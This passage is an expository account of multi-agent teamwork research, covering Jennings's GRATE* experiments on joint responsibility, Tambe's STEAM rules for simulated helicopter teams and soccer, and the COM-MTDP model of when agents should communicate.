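His model has two levels of commitment, one to a goal and one to a plan for reaching it, while STEAM, a later system for simulated helicopter teams, has more levels.

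### How a team forms

Jennings built joint responsibility into a new version of his system, called GRATE*. He wrote it as a set of rules, because a program that proved theorems in the full logic would have used too much computing time. To simplify the problem further, he assumed that messages always arrive after a delay that every agent knows, that the agents share a clock, and that they can predict how long each task will take. Instead of the infinite levels of mutual belief, the agents go only one level beyond "everybody knows". Because messages always arrive, an agent has done its duty to inform once it has sent a message and the known delay has passed.

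The agent that first notices a need for joint action becomes the organizer. In Jennings's worked example this is the diagnoser. It then goes through five steps:

1. *Deciding whether to form a team.* The organizer counts the tasks in the plan that it cannot do itself. If there are only a few, it simply asks for help with them. If the number exceeds a threshold set by the designer, it forms a team.
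2. *Recruiting.* It writes to every agent that it believes could do part of the work, stating the purpose, the other candidates, the priority and the expected result. An agent that answers yes also accepts that the team needs a common plan and that it will follow the rules of joint responsibility.
3. *Selecting.* From those willing, the organizer chooses as few members as possible. A small team needs fewer messages, and each member has more to lose by defaulting.
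4. *Agreeing times.* The organizer takes the tasks in chronological order and proposes a time for each. The recipient checks the proposal against its existing commitments. If there is a clash, it postpones whichever task has the lower priority. When that is the new task, it offers the organizer a later time. The organizer then adjusts the remaining times, or looks for another agent if the offer doesn't suit.
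5. *Starting.* The organizer sends the final plan to all the members, and the joint action begins.

An agent that agrees to a time may have to move several other tasks. In one example, the blackout identifier receives a proposal to work out the blackout area from time 20 to time 35, with priority 7. It has already planned to check the conditions for restoring supply from 19 to 29, with priority 6, and to update its model of the network from 38 to 44, with priority 3. It accepts the new task and moves the check to 36–46. The check now overlaps with the update, so the agent moves the update to 47–53.

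### What happens when a member withdraws

While the team is working, each agent checks whether its commitments still make sense. *Using joint responsibility to co-ordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999, a reprint of a 1992 conference paper) describes what happens when a commitment no longer does. The agent suspends its part of the joint work and looks for a remedy. It then tells the others that it is no longer committed, why, and what remedy it proposes, if it has found one.

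If the blackout identifier is going to be late, for example, it sends the others the new time. The diagnoser checks whether the delay affects its own work. If so, it postpones its detailed diagnosis and tries to do other tasks in the meantime. If the monitor reports that the fault was transient, all three agents stop because there is nothing to repair.

GRATE* agents also announce every success to the whole team, but in later experiments with a simulated escort and transport, always announcing success was sometimes worse than staying silent.

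### Five kinds of breakdown

To test the model, Jennings compared three ways of organizing the same agents, all programmed in GRATE*. The *responsible* team followed the rules above. In the *implicit group*, the agents formed no team and had no joint intentions, but each knew what kinds of information the others wanted and sent it to them. The *selfish* agents formed a team and agreed on a plan as the responsible ones did, but an agent that discovered a problem stopped work without telling anyone.

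He measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between the event that caused a breakdown and the moment an agent stopped its part of the joint work. If a fault proves transient at cycle 10 and the diagnoser stops at cycle 15, it has wasted 5 cycles. Its work before cycle 10 doesn't count, because it was reasonable at the time. A complete diagnosis took 68 cycles, and he caused breakdowns at different points during it. A message took one cycle to arrive, and he put no limit on the agents' reasoning about cooperation.

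| Breakdown | What happened in the test | Implicit group | Selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation lacking | The monitor found that the fault was transient | Stopped as quickly as the responsible team | Others worked on |
| Goal unattainable | The diagnoser found that it had too little data | Others worked on | Others worked on |
| Plan invalid | The monitor found a critical change in the network | Stopped as quickly as the responsible team | Others worked on |
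| Plan unattainable | The monitor lost its data feed | Others worked on | Others worked on |
| Plan violated | Extra tasks delayed parts of the plan | Others waited, unaware of the delay | Not tested |

In the responsible team, most of the waste came from the time it took an agent to notice a problem, since it could not inform the others until then. The monitor worked in rounds of 7 cycles and recognised a transient fault only at the end of a round. The diagnoser stopped one message delay later. When the diagnoser lacked data, the waste could be substantial even in this team, because it discovered this only on finishing a task, and its detailed diagnosis took a very long time.

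In the selfish organization, the diagnoser was not told when a fault was transient and carried on to the end, so an early breakdown wasted much more work than a late one. In both the selfish and the implicit organizations, the monitor would have kept watching indefinitely after the diagnoser gave up for lack of data, so Jennings had to add a time limit of 80 cycles.

The implicit group did as well as the responsible team when the bad news was data that another agent already needed. The diagnoser started work when the state of the network changed, so the monitor sent it such changes, including the news that the fault had gone. When the diagnoser heard of a critical change, it updated its model, first stopping every task that used the old one. But when the diagnoser ran out of data or the monitor lost its feed, the change was in the agent's own work. Agents in the implicit group did not normally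 report such changes because there were too many of them. An agent with a joint intention knows which of these changes its colleagues need to hear about.

To test violated plans, Jennings gave the agents varying numbers of unrelated tasks, each lasting 3 cycles, and averaged the results over 100 runs. As more tasks arrived, the responsible team's diagnosis fell behind more slowly than the implicit group's, and the effort its agents spent on it barely changed. In the implicit group, the monitor and the diagnoser sat idle while they waited for results that a colleague had postponed. Jennings had made the three diagnosis tasks more dependent on one another for this test, and acknowledged that the difference would have been smaller in the original set-up.

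This was also the only test in which the team repaired its plan. After every other kind of breakdown the agents stopped, whether they had lost the goal or only the plan. Jennings separated the two commitments because a team can replan, but he tested only rescheduling and never had a team look for a different plan. His results for an unattainable plan may also exaggerate the waste. He counts all the work that the diagnoser and the blackout identifier do without the monitor as wasted, although he says they might reasonably carry on in the hope that nothing important would change.

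### More frequent failures

In his next experiments, Jennings varied the chance of a breakdown from 0 to 100 per cent. Each cause was equally likely, as was each possible time of breakdown. He again averaged the results over 100 runs. Waste rose with the chance of a breakdown in all three organizations, but it rose least in the responsible team and most among the selfish agents.

The size of the responsible team's advantage over the implicit group depends on this even mix of causes. The implicit group would have done almost as well on a network where most breakdowns were transient faults or critical changes, because it handled both without a joint intention.

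The selfish agents formed a team and still did worse than agents that formed none. This shows that an agreed plan does not keep a team coordinated if its members keep problems to themselves. It doesn't show that forming a team is harmful in itself, because Jennings had also switched off the informal exchange of information that helped the implicit group. He concluded that self-interest may explain why agents join a team but is a poor rule for how they should behave within it. An agent that reports a transient fault spends effort on a message and gains nothing from it, while the other members are spared useless work. In GRATE*, the designer settles this conflict by building the duty to inform into every agent.

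### What the responsible team pays

The main drawback of joint responsibility in GRATE* was a slow start. With a message delay of one cycle, the responsible team began its diagnosis at cycle 19. In the implicit group, the monitor began at cycle 7, and the other two agents started as soon as its message reached them. When Jennings raised the delay to 15 cycles, the responsible team did not begin until cycle 131, while the monitor in the implicit group still began at cycle 7. The extra wait was longer than the 68 cycles needed for the diagnosis. Longer delays also wasted more work after a breakdown, because agents that had not yet heard about it kept working for longer.

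The reasoning took less processing than he had expected. He lowered the limit on how many cooperation rules an agent could apply in each cycle from fifteen, which was effectively no limit, to one. With a limit of five or more, the responsible team and the implicit group needed about the same amount of processing. Below five, the responsible team fell further behind the implicit group.

Jennings attributed the slow start to the GRATE* protocol rather than to joint responsibility itself. The organizer built every team from scratch and agreed on the time of each action separately, even if the same agents had done the same job before. In the implicit group, the designer had settled most of this in advance. A responsible team could also reuse earlier arrangements, though he doubted it would ever start as quickly as agents that made no joint plan.

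Jennings's measure of wasted effort does not include the effort of forming the team. If nothing goes wrong, the responsible team wastes nothing by this measure but still finishes later than the implicit group. The experiments therefore don't show how often joint work has to fail before the protocol is worth its overhead. Jennings recommended the protocol for changeable and unpredictable settings, and warned that the overhead might be prohibitive where joint actions rarely go wrong.

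## A simulated helicopter company: forming and ending joint intentions in STEAM

Simulated combat is the kind of unpredictable setting that Jennings had in mind for his protocol, but its teams can have many more than three members. In the mid-1990s Milind Tambe and his colleagues at the University of Southern California were building software pilots for a battlefield simulator used in military training. The simulator's standard vehicles could follow a route or attack an objective, but a human controller had to guide them from one task to the next. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997) explains that the new pilots were meant to fly whole missions by themselves. One person playing a battalion commander could then direct three companies, or 18 to 24 helicopters, by writing their orders.

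A company has up to eight attack helicopters, each flown by a separate program. In a typical mission, the company flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts go ahead to the battle position, the area from which it will attack. When the scouts report back, the others move up. Each helicopter hides behind a ridge, rises to fire missiles at the enemy, and drops out of sight again. Afterwards the company regroups and flies home.

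### Coordination written by hand

In the first version, the programmers gave each pilot specific instructions for coordinating with the others. A scout had a step for telling the pilots at the holding point that it had finished, and each pilot except the leader had a "partner" to follow in formation. Eventually all coordination within the company went through these partners. *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (Tambe, 1996) reports that in a three-day exercise in October 1995, with up to 400 agents, the company's helicopter tactics were adequate but its teamwork kept breaking down.

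In 1997 Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, listed nine failures from the demonstrations and exercises of 1995 and 1996. Four of them, given here with his numbers, show what happens when agents start or stop a joint activity separately:

- *Failure 1.* The commander broke off the fight and flew home alone, abandoning the rest of the company at the battle position.
- *Failure 3.* One pilot processed its orders before the others did and flew off towards the battle position, leaving its teammates at the home base.
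- *Failure 6.* The commander sent instructions to some members while they were busy with other tasks. The instructions were lost, and these members could not choose the right actions.
- *Failure 7.* While the company was evading an enemy vehicle, one pilot destroyed the vehicle with gunfire but told nobody. The company went on to plan a long detour around it.

The other five involved crashed helicopters, an unassigned role, spent ammunition and radio interference.

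The commander flew home alone because its partner had been shot down, and it had no instructions for coordinating with anyone else. At first, Tambe's group fixed such failures by adding instructions. But they found each gap only when it caused a failure, and new gaps kept appearing as the missions became more complex. Instructions written for helicopters were also of little use for other kinds of teams.

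Tambe concluded that the pilots lacked any representation of what they were doing as a team. Each pilot's plan listed only its own activities and did not show that attacking the enemy involved the whole company while hiding behind a ridge involved one helicopter. Such a plan could not include some team activities, such as "travelling overwatch", in which one subteam flies ahead while another covers it, because no single pilot performs the whole activity. Pilots also became confused at waypoints, the marked points along a route. When the leader of a formation reached one, some of those trailing behind concluded that they had not reached it themselves, although it is enough for the team to arrive when the company is flying there as a team.

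### Team operators and the team state

Tambe's solution was STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), a set of 283 general rules about teamwork that every pilot has alongside its knowledge of helicopters. It runs on Soar, a general architecture for building agents. A Soar agent acts by selecting *operators*, which are plan steps with rules for starting them, carrying them out and ending them. STEAM adds *team operators* for a team or subteam to carry out. When an agent selects an operator, it labels it with who will carry it out, and the label makes it either a team operator or an individual one. The same plan can therefore serve teams of different sizes.

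To carry out a team operator, the members must first form a joint intention to do so. That joint intention can lead to others, and eventually to individual intentions:

```
execute-mission         joint intention of the company
    fly-flight-plan     joint intention of the company
    engage              joint intention of the company
        employ-weapons  individual intention of each pilot
```

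The agents build this hierarchy as the mission unfolds. A joint intention to complete the mission would not be enough by itself, because members could pursue it in ways that cancelled each other out. Jennings's teams committed themselves to one common plan, whereas a STEAM team agrees on each team step as it comes up. The hierarchy can have as many levels as the mission needs. If a step belongs to a subteam, only that subteam forms a joint intention to do it. The other members need to know whether the subteam still intends to do the step, but they don't need to know how it will do it.

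The balance between joint and individual intentions changes during a mission. In a run of an earlier version of STEAM, Tambe found that about 80 per cent of the operators in a pilot's hierarchy were team operators while the company flew in close formation. During the attack the figure fell to 33 per cent, because each pilot largely chose its own moves.

Each agent also keeps a private state for its own beliefs and a *team state* for what it takes the team to believe mutually. The team state includes who the members are, who leads them, which radio channels they use and which route they are flying. The agents share no memory, so each has its own copy of the team state, plus a separate team state for each subteam it belongs to.

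To keep these copies consistent, STEAM lets only the team operators of a team or subteam change its team state. When a pilot sees a tank, it records the tank in its private state, but it cannot by itself add to the team state that the company knows about the tank. The pilot can then compare the two states to see what its teammates may still need to hear.

### Agreeing to start

In the earlier version, each pilot selected the next team operator on its own and assumed, sometimes wrongly, that the others had selected the same one. STEAM instead uses a protocol to form a joint intention, based on the requests and confirmations that Smith and Cohen had defined.

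The protocol has to deal with a gap in the theory. A joint commitment does not exist until every member has agreed to it, so its duty to inform does not apply while the members are still answering. Suppose a commander asks seven pilots to begin a mission, three agree, and headquarters then cancels it. No joint commitment requires the commander to tell those three pilots about the cancellation.

Smith and Cohen filled this gap with an interim commitment called a *persistent weak achievement goal*, or PWAG:

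```
(PWAG x y p q)  =  [¬(BEL x p)   ∧  (PGOAL x p)]
                ∨  [(BEL x p)    ∧  (PGOAL x ◇(MB x y p))]
                ∨  [(BEL x □¬p)  ∧  (PGOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))]
                ∨  [(BEL x ¬q)   ∧  (PGOAL x ◇(MB x y ¬q))]
```

A PWAG has the same four lines as the weak goal, including the one added later for irrelevance, but each ordinary goal is now a persistent goal. An agent with a PWAG is committed to achieving *p* or, if it finds that *p* is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, to making that a mutual belief of the team. It can take on this commitment before anyone else has agreed.

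An agent that makes a request takes on a persistent weak achievement goal (PWAG) towards the other agent, and is committed at least to getting this across. If it believes that the message has failed, it has to try again. By confirming, the other agent takes on a matching PWAG. Smith and Cohen proved that the two agents then have a joint commitment, provided they mutually know that the request and the confirmation took place. If the other agent refuses, the asker no longer has a commitment to it. The asker may still want the task done and can look for help elsewhere.

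STEAM extends this exchange to a whole team:

1. The team leader broadcasts a request to carry out a certain team operator, and takes on a PWAG to do so. If the team has not formed the joint intention within a time limit, the leader repeats the request.
2. The other members wait for the leader's message. They then take turns to broadcast that they have taken on the PWAG too.
3. When every member has done so, the team has a joint intention and begins to act.

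If any agent with a PWAG learns during this exchange that the operator is already achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, it has to tell the others. In the example above, the commander would have to pass on the cancellation.

The protocol prevents the third failure on Tambe's list because a pilot that reads its orders early cannot start the mission until everyone has confirmed. It also deals with the sixth, because if a member is too busy to take in the leader's message and does not confirm, the leader repeats the request and the others wait.

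Like the protocol in GRATE*, this one delays the start and uses a lot of messages. STEAM agents therefore skip it when they judge that the risk of acting without it is too small to justify the delay and the messages.

They also depend on a leader to settle disagreements. In the theory, a single agent's refusal prevents a joint commitment. In STEAM, a member that would have chosen a different operator accepts the leader's choice. It can still report that the chosen operator has become impossible, but it cannot argue for a better one. Tambe left negotiation between members to future work.

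### Ending the flight plan

Once the joint intention exists, every member repeatedly checks whether the team operator should end. Suppose the company is flying home and pilot 4 sees enemy tanks on the route. The pseudo-code in the appendix to Tambe's paper, together with his sample rules, gives the following steps:

1. *Match.* Pilot 4 now has a private belief about the tanks. It finds that this belief matches one of the conditions that make the operator *fly-flight-plan* unachievable.
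2. *Compare.* The pilot looks for the same fact in its team state. The fact is missing, so the pilot creates a goal of communicating it. If the fact were already there, the pilot would take the company to know about the tanks and would have nothing to report.
3. *Send.* If the message is worth its cost, the pilot broadcasts it.
4. *Update.* The pilot adds the fact to its team state and marks the flight plan as unachievable. Each member that receives the message checks the fact against the flight plan's ending conditions, then updates its own copy in the same way.
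5. *End.* The joint intention to fly the flight plan is over, and the company can turn to evading the tanks.

Tambe gives the message that pilot 4 sends, in which the pilot's label is v4:

```
v4 terminate-JPG fly-flight-plan evade tank elaborations 61000 41000 right
```

The first part is an instruction for the company to end its joint commitment, or JPG, to the flight plan so it can evade a tank. The numbers after "elaborations" are the tank's coordinates, and "right" is its direction.

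Joint-intention theory accounts only for the first part, since it requires pilot 4 to make the company believe that the flight plan has ended. The pilots also need to know which way to turn. In STEAM, the designer can declare that one operator depends on information obtained during another. Here *evade* depends on the tank's position, so pilot 4 adds the position to its message. Scouts likewise include the enemy's coordinates when they report that they have finished, because the others need them to choose their firing positions. An alternative theory of collaboration, SharedPlans, would let agents work out for themselves what information their teammates need, but Tambe avoided this extra reasoning by having the designer declare it.

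The same loop prevents the first and seventh failures. When the commander comes to believe that the engagement is complete, it finds that this is missing from its team state, so it has to tell the company before it can end the operator *engage* and go home. Likewise, the pilot that destroys the enemy vehicle has to tell the others that they no longer need a detour.

Every team member confirms the start of an operator, but a single broadcast is enough to end it, and the sender updates its team state without waiting for a reply. In Smith and Cohen's account of how a team disbands, an agent that has finished the task tells its partner, which replies that it believes this. The two mutually believe that the task is done only after the second message. STEAM leaves out that message and so relies on the first one arriving.

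STEAM can also leave out the first message. If pilot 4 decides at the third step that a broadcast isn't worth sending, the pseudo-code still has it update its team state and end the operator, on the assumption that the others will find out on their own. Each agent's team state is therefore only its estimate of what the team mutually believes. If a pilot misjudges what its teammates can see, their copies of the team state will differ from its own, and some teammates will keep flying a plan that the pilot considers finished.

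### Telling only the subteam

An agent can hold several joint intentions at once, some with the whole team and some with a subteam. When a joint intention ends, the agent informs only those who share it. For example, if two helicopters are hiding and watching the enemy as a subteam and one learns something that ends this activity, it may tell only the other, while the rest of the company continues with the mission.

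Tambe's group later used the same mechanism in simulated soccer. *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts* (Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues, 1999) describes a subteam that defends the goal. Its players normally carry out *simple-defense*, taking up positions and watching for the ball. Each player sees only what is in front of it, so it can miss the ball's approach. The first to see the ball close by declares *simple-defense* irrelevant, and the subteam switches to *careful-defense*, trying to intercept the ball and clear it. When any player sees that the ball is far enough away, it announces that *careful-defense* has been achieved, and they all return to their positions.

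### How much of STEAM carried over

Tambe wanted rules that designers could reuse for other teams. By 1997 he had applied STEAM in three domains. *Attack* simulates the helicopter company, and *Transport* simulates escort helicopters protecting others that carry troops from ships to land. *RoboCup* is simulated soccer, played as part of an international tournament.

| Domain | Largest team | Rules per agent | STEAM rules used | Reuse | Team operators |
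|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 | 1,575 | 283 | first use | 17 |
| Transport | 16 | 1,333 | 283 | 100% | 14 |
| RoboCup | 11 | 454 | 110 | 38% | 11 |

The developers wrote no new coordination or communication rules for Transport, even though its teams could be twice as large. But both teams flew helicopters on military missions in the same simulator, so soccer was a harder test of whether the rules were general.

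The soccer players used only 38 per cent of the rules because they were poor at judging positions and following what others were doing. For example, they often could not tell that a teammate had failed to complete a pass, so they did not use the rules for detecting and repairing such failures. Tambe hoped that reuse would rise as the players improved, but two years later Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues still reported 35 to 45 per cent. *Experiences acquired in the design of RoboCup teams* (Marsella, Adibi and colleagues, 2001) confirms that neither of the group's first two soccer teams used the part of STEAM that reorganizes a team.

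Tambe estimated how much programming the general rules had saved in Attack, though nobody built a version without them for comparison. Without the rules, each of the 17 team operators would have needed its own steps for requesting, confirming and ending a commitment, or 51 in all. Choosing when to send each message would have taken many more steps.

Reusing rules saves work but does not show that the rules improve a team. The simulated helicopter pilots took part in about ten military exercises, and the human pilots who designed their missions evaluated them favourably. Tambe also reported that test runs of Attack avoided almost all the earlier failures, including the four described above, but he did not publish a count of failures with and without STEAM.

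The soccer teams provide a more direct comparison because Tambe and colleagues had them play both with STEAM's messages and without any. Removing the messages in effect switched off the part of STEAM that the teams used. The 1997 team did significantly better with messages. Against one strong opponent it lost by an average of 3.4 goals instead of 4.4, and against another it won by an average of 3.3 instead of 1.7. For the 1998 team, messages made no significant difference against either opponent, even over more than 200 games.

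The 1998 players could work out their own position and the ball's, so they could usually tell when to end *careful-defense*. The duty to inform helped the 1997 players, who could not do this. They relied on a teammate that happened to stay in a known place, such as the goal, and was committed to telling them when the ball was far away.

### What the designer still has to write

The helicopter company's developers had to list the events that end each team operator, but they did not have to decide in advance who should tell whom about each event. When military experts wanted the company to evade enemy vehicles on its route instead of flying over them, the developers added one condition to *fly-flight-plan* and the evasive manoeuvres. STEAM's general rules then ensured that the first pilot to see a vehicle would tell the others.

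A tank on the route makes the flight plan unachievable because a designer has listed enemy vehicles among the conditions that end it, even though following the plan is still strictly possible. If a pilot discovers something that matches no listed condition, these rules give it no reason to send a message, however much the discovery matters to the team. For example, a pilot that destroys an enemy vehicle will report it only if the designer has specified that this makes the detour irrelevant. The designer still has to foresee such cases in STEAM, though fewer of them than with hand-written coordination.

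The same was true of STEAM's successor, TEAMCORE, which combines existing agents into teams. *Toward Team-Oriented Programming* (Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues, 1999) describes how it gives each agent a separate "wrapper" program that contains the STEAM rules and handles teamwork for it. The wrappers work out which messages to send and have their agents watch for relevant events, but a programmer still has to write the conditions under which each team goal starts and ends. In a simulated evacuation of civilians, TEAMCORE coordinated at least eleven agents, written by different developers in four programming languages. They included helicopter pilots, a route planner and a program that gathered information about hazards. *Evolution of a Teamwork Model* (2005) lists further uses of the STEAM rules in rescue work and in teams that support human organizations.

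## An escort and a transport: when telling the team is worth the cost

A helicopter pilot that keeps flying a route its company has abandoned harms the team, but every message that would prevent this also has drawbacks. Joint-intention theory requires a member who learns that a goal has ended to make this mutually believed, and it doesn't account for those drawbacks. Tambe had to consider them because a STEAM company starts and ends many team operators during a mission, the messages take up a lot of the agents' capacity, and sending them in hostile territory can be dangerous. He therefore gave each agent a rule for deciding which messages are worth sending.

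### Comparing a message with silence

Suppose a pilot learns a fact that ends the current team operator. It can broadcast the fact or stay silent. Tambe compared the two choices using four quantities, all of them measured for the team as a whole:

- *B* is the benefit to the team of ending the operator.
- *C<sub>c</sub>* is the cost of the message.
- *τ* (tau) is the probability that the others don't all know the fact.
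- *C<sub>mt</sub>* is the cost of miscoordination, which is what the team loses if some members act on the end of the commitment while others do not yet know of it.

If the pilot broadcasts and the radio is reliable, everyone knows the fact and the team gets *B* minus the cost of the message. If the pilot stays silent, there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − τ the others knew anyway, and the team gets the whole of *B*. With probability τ they did not, and the team gets *B* minus the cost of miscoordination. On average, silence is therefore worth B − τ × C<sub>mt</sub>, and the pilot should speak when

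```
B − C_c  >  B − τ × C_mt

which is the same as

τ × C_mt  >  C_c
```

*B* drops out because the team gets it either way. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| What the pilot has learned | τ | C<sub>mt</sub> | τ × C<sub>mt</sub> | C<sub>c</sub> | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has reached a waypoint, in clear weather | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | Stay silent |
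| The company has reached a waypoint, in fog | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Tell |
| There are enemy tanks on the route, in clear weather | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2 | Tell |
| The company has reached a waypoint, in fog, and messages cost more | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Stay silent |

Tambe's pilots behaved like this. In good visibility they did not report waypoints, but they did report tanks, because a mistake about tanks would be so serious that even a small chance of one justified a message. If only one helicopter is left, τ is zero and the helicopter sends nothing.

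STEAM agents use a similar rule before they start a team operator. They exchange the full set of requests and confirmations only if the cost of starting without a joint commitment, multiplied by the probability that the team does not yet have one, exceeds the cost of the messages.

Tambe argued that this selectivity need not violate joint-intention theory, because the theory requires a commitment to reach mutual belief but doesn't say how. This is a good defence of the pilot in clear weather, which can assume that the others have seen the waypoint too. It doesn't work for the last row of the table, where the others probably don't know that they have reached the waypoint and the pilot stays silent because their ignorance does little harm. In that case the team doesn't reach mutual belief, and the pilot does nothing to bring it about.

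In practice the agents use only the values low, medium and high instead of exact numbers. In one of Tambe's sample rules, a low τ and a high cost of miscoordination make the expected cost of silence medium, so the agent speaks if the cost of a message is low. The designer supplies the costs. To estimate τ, an agent assumes that its teammates have the same sensors, so a teammate beside it can see whatever it sees.

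An agent judges whether the team is already committed to the next operator by looking at how it selected that operator itself. If the same pilots have just finished another team operator together and only one next step is possible, they are probably all about to take it. If the agent picked at random from several equally good options, its teammates may have picked differently, so it asks them first. Agents' estimates sometimes differ. An agent that starts too early will receive requests from the others, then stop and go through the exchange with them. An agent that waits unnecessarily will receive unexpected messages and work out from them how far the team has got.

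### When the pilot isn't sure

A pilot may see a tank without knowing whether it is close enough to threaten the company. If the pilot announces that the flight plan has ended and turns out to be wrong, the team has abandoned a good plan. Tambe added two quantities to cover this case: *δ* (delta), the probability that the event really does end the joint intention, and *C<sub>n</sub>*, the nuisance cost of a false announcement. The pilot should now announce the end only if

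```
δ × τ × C_mt  >  C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n
```

When the pilot is certain, δ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that δ is 0.2, τ is 0.5, miscoordination costs 100, a message costs 2 and a false alarm costs 20. The left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 and the right side is 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 18, so the pilot should not announce that the plan is over. But silence still has an expected cost of 10, well above the message's cost of 2.

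For such cases Tambe introduced a weaker message, which reports only a *threat* to the joint intention. It has no nuisance cost, because it doesn't make anyone abandon the plan. But if the danger is real, a warning helps the team less than a clear announcement would. If that difference is 15, a warning has an expected cost of 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5, and the pilot should send it. If the pilot were certain of the danger, the cost would be 17 for a warning and only 2 for an announcement, so the pilot should announce the end.

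STEAM agents also send threat messages about themselves. A pilot that can no longer do its part reports this as a threat, because the rest of the company may be able to manage without it.

### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested the rule on three versions of the Attack company, each with four pilots and the same costs. The *balanced* team used the rule. The *cautious* team ignored it and always communicated. The *reckless* team sent a message only if the cost of miscoordination was high, however likely it was that the others didn't know. All three flew the mission under six conditions:

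| Condition | What was different | What the balanced team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the normal mission | Completed the mission |
| 2 | All the pilots could hear messages that normally reached only the commander | Sent fewer messages |
| 3 | As in 2, and messages cost more | Sent few messages |
| 4 | As in 3, and attacking at the same moment mattered less | Sent few messages |
| 5 | As in 1, but with poor visibility | Reported waypoints |
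| 6 | As in 5, and the company could choose to halt at certain points | Also agreed each time whether to halt or fly on |

The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. It did not cut back in conditions 2 to 4, when its members had less need to talk.

In the normal mission, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because one pilot did not pass on a fact that the others probably didn't know and that had only a medium cost of miscoordination. Tambe designed condition 2 partly to get the team past that point. In that condition, the team reached the battle position but left some members stranded there because it failed to send other important messages.

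Messages also limited the size of the cautious team. Tambe ran each team on a single workstation, and the cautious team could not keep up with real time if it had more than six helicopters in Attack or seven in Transport. A faster computer would raise these limits, but the balanced team flew with more helicopters on the same machine.

The two successful teams also sent their messages at different times. The cautious team sent most of its messages in the phases when the pilots were doing the most as a team, and the correlation between messages and team activity was 0.80. For the balanced team the correlation was −0.34, as its members sent few messages while their joint work was going smoothly.

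In Transport, however, the reckless team completed its mission with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. Tambe accepted that his rule could be improved. He then changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point, and the balanced team coped but the reckless team did not. The first run still suggests that the balanced team sent messages it didn't need. Tambe could not say how many, because he had compared his rule only with two extremes and did not know what the best possible team would have done.

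### Putting a price on mutual belief

To find out, Pynadath and Tambe (2011; first published in 2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, built a mathematical model in which they could calculate the value of any rule for communicating. They called it COM-MTDP, after the title. A designer using the model has to list the possible states of the world, the actions and messages available to each agent, and the probabilities of what will happen and what each agent will see. Time passes in steps, and in each step:

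1. Each agent observes something and adds it to its memory of everything it has seen and heard so far.
2. Each agent uses this memory to choose a message, or silence. All messages arrive immediately and without errors.
3. Each agent takes in the messages and chooses an action.
4. The whole team receives one reward, minus the cost of any messages, and the world moves to its next state.

A *policy* is a complete set of instructions for choosing messages and actions, and its value is the total reward the team can expect from it over a fixed number of steps. Sending a message brings no reward by itself in this model, so it is worthwhile only if it leads someone to act differently and the team gains more reward from that change than it loses by sending the message.

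In joint-intention theory, a team needs a joint commitment. Pynadath and Tambe required only that a team's agents share a goal and have no private ones. They treated joint commitments and mutual belief as possible ways to increase the team's reward, so they could measure how much each one helped.

### The escort's decision

In their test, two helicopters, an escort and a transport, fly in a straight line to the same destination. An enemy radar stands at one of eight points along the way, and neither pilot knows which. Only the escort can destroy the radar, once it gets there. The enemy will destroy the transport if it flies at its normal height while the radar is working, so it flies close to the ground at half speed until it knows that the radar is gone.

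The two pilots have a joint commitment to destroy the radar. Once the escort has destroyed it, it has to decide whether to tell the transport, which may not have seen it happen. If the transport doesn't find out, it will fly low all the way and arrive late. The team earns a reward for every step that each helicopter spends at the destination, so a late arrival reduces the total reward.

The time the news saves depends on where the radar was. In the model, a transport that flies low all the way needs 20 steps. If the escort destroys a radar at the first of the eight points and says so, the transport arrives 9 steps sooner, compared with only 5 steps sooner for a radar at the last point.

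Pynadath and Tambe varied two things. *Observability* ran from 0, where the transport never sees the radar destroyed, to 1, where it always does. In between, its chance of seeing this was lower the further away it was. The cost of a message also ran from 0 to 1. With both rising in steps of 0.1, they had 121 versions of the mission. For each they calculated the value of several policies:

- *Always tell.* The escort reports its success at once, as the agents in GRATE* do.
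- *Silent.* The escort never reports.
- *STEAM.* The escort applies Tambe's rule, with the cost of miscoordination set to low in one version and medium in another.
- *Locally optimal.* On destroying the radar, the escort works out whether telling the transport at that moment would raise the team's expected reward. It considers every past that fits what it knows and every possible future.
- *Globally optimal.* A computer searches all possible policies for the best one.

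The table gives the reward that the team can expect to lose by following each of the simpler policies instead of the locally optimal one:

| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Silent | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always telling the transport did worst when the penalty for sending a message was high and the transport could see well. At the extreme, the escort took the full penalty of 1 to tell the transport something it had just seen for itself. Never telling it did worst when the penalty was low and the transport could see little.

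On average, these two policies lost almost the same amount. But the averages give all 121 versions equal weight, and a real mission will be like only a few of them, so a designer's choice between the policies still matters. For a broad range of missions, Pynadath and Tambe confirmed Jennings's finding that reporting beats silence, but they also found many where silence was better.

STEAM mostly followed whichever of the two fixed policies was better, and so lost much less on average. Its main weakness was that in any one version of the mission it either always told the transport or never did, whereas the locally optimal escort could decide flight by flight. Even when the penalty for sending a message was high, a message was worth sending if the transport still had a long way to go.

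With a medium cost of miscoordination, STEAM also tended to send too many messages when observability was low and messages were expensive. Pynadath and Tambe chose this setting to recreate the earlier Transport run, in which the team needed almost no messages. Tambe had treated the unnecessary messages in that run as an exception, but in the new model they appeared across a range of missions.

### When mutual belief isn't worth having

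Unless observability is 1, the two pilots can be sure of reaching mutual belief about the radar only if the escort sends a message. Yet in many versions of the mission, the locally optimal escort sends fewer than one message per flight on average, so on some flights it does better not to tell the transport. For example, if the escort destroys the radar late in the flight, telling the transport may save too few steps to justify the message.

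The escort on such a flight still has a duty to inform the transport, but doing so would lower the team's reward. This doesn't make the theory inconsistent, since it was never a theory of how to maximize reward. But a team that always carries out this duty will sometimes lose more reward by communicating than it gains from the information.

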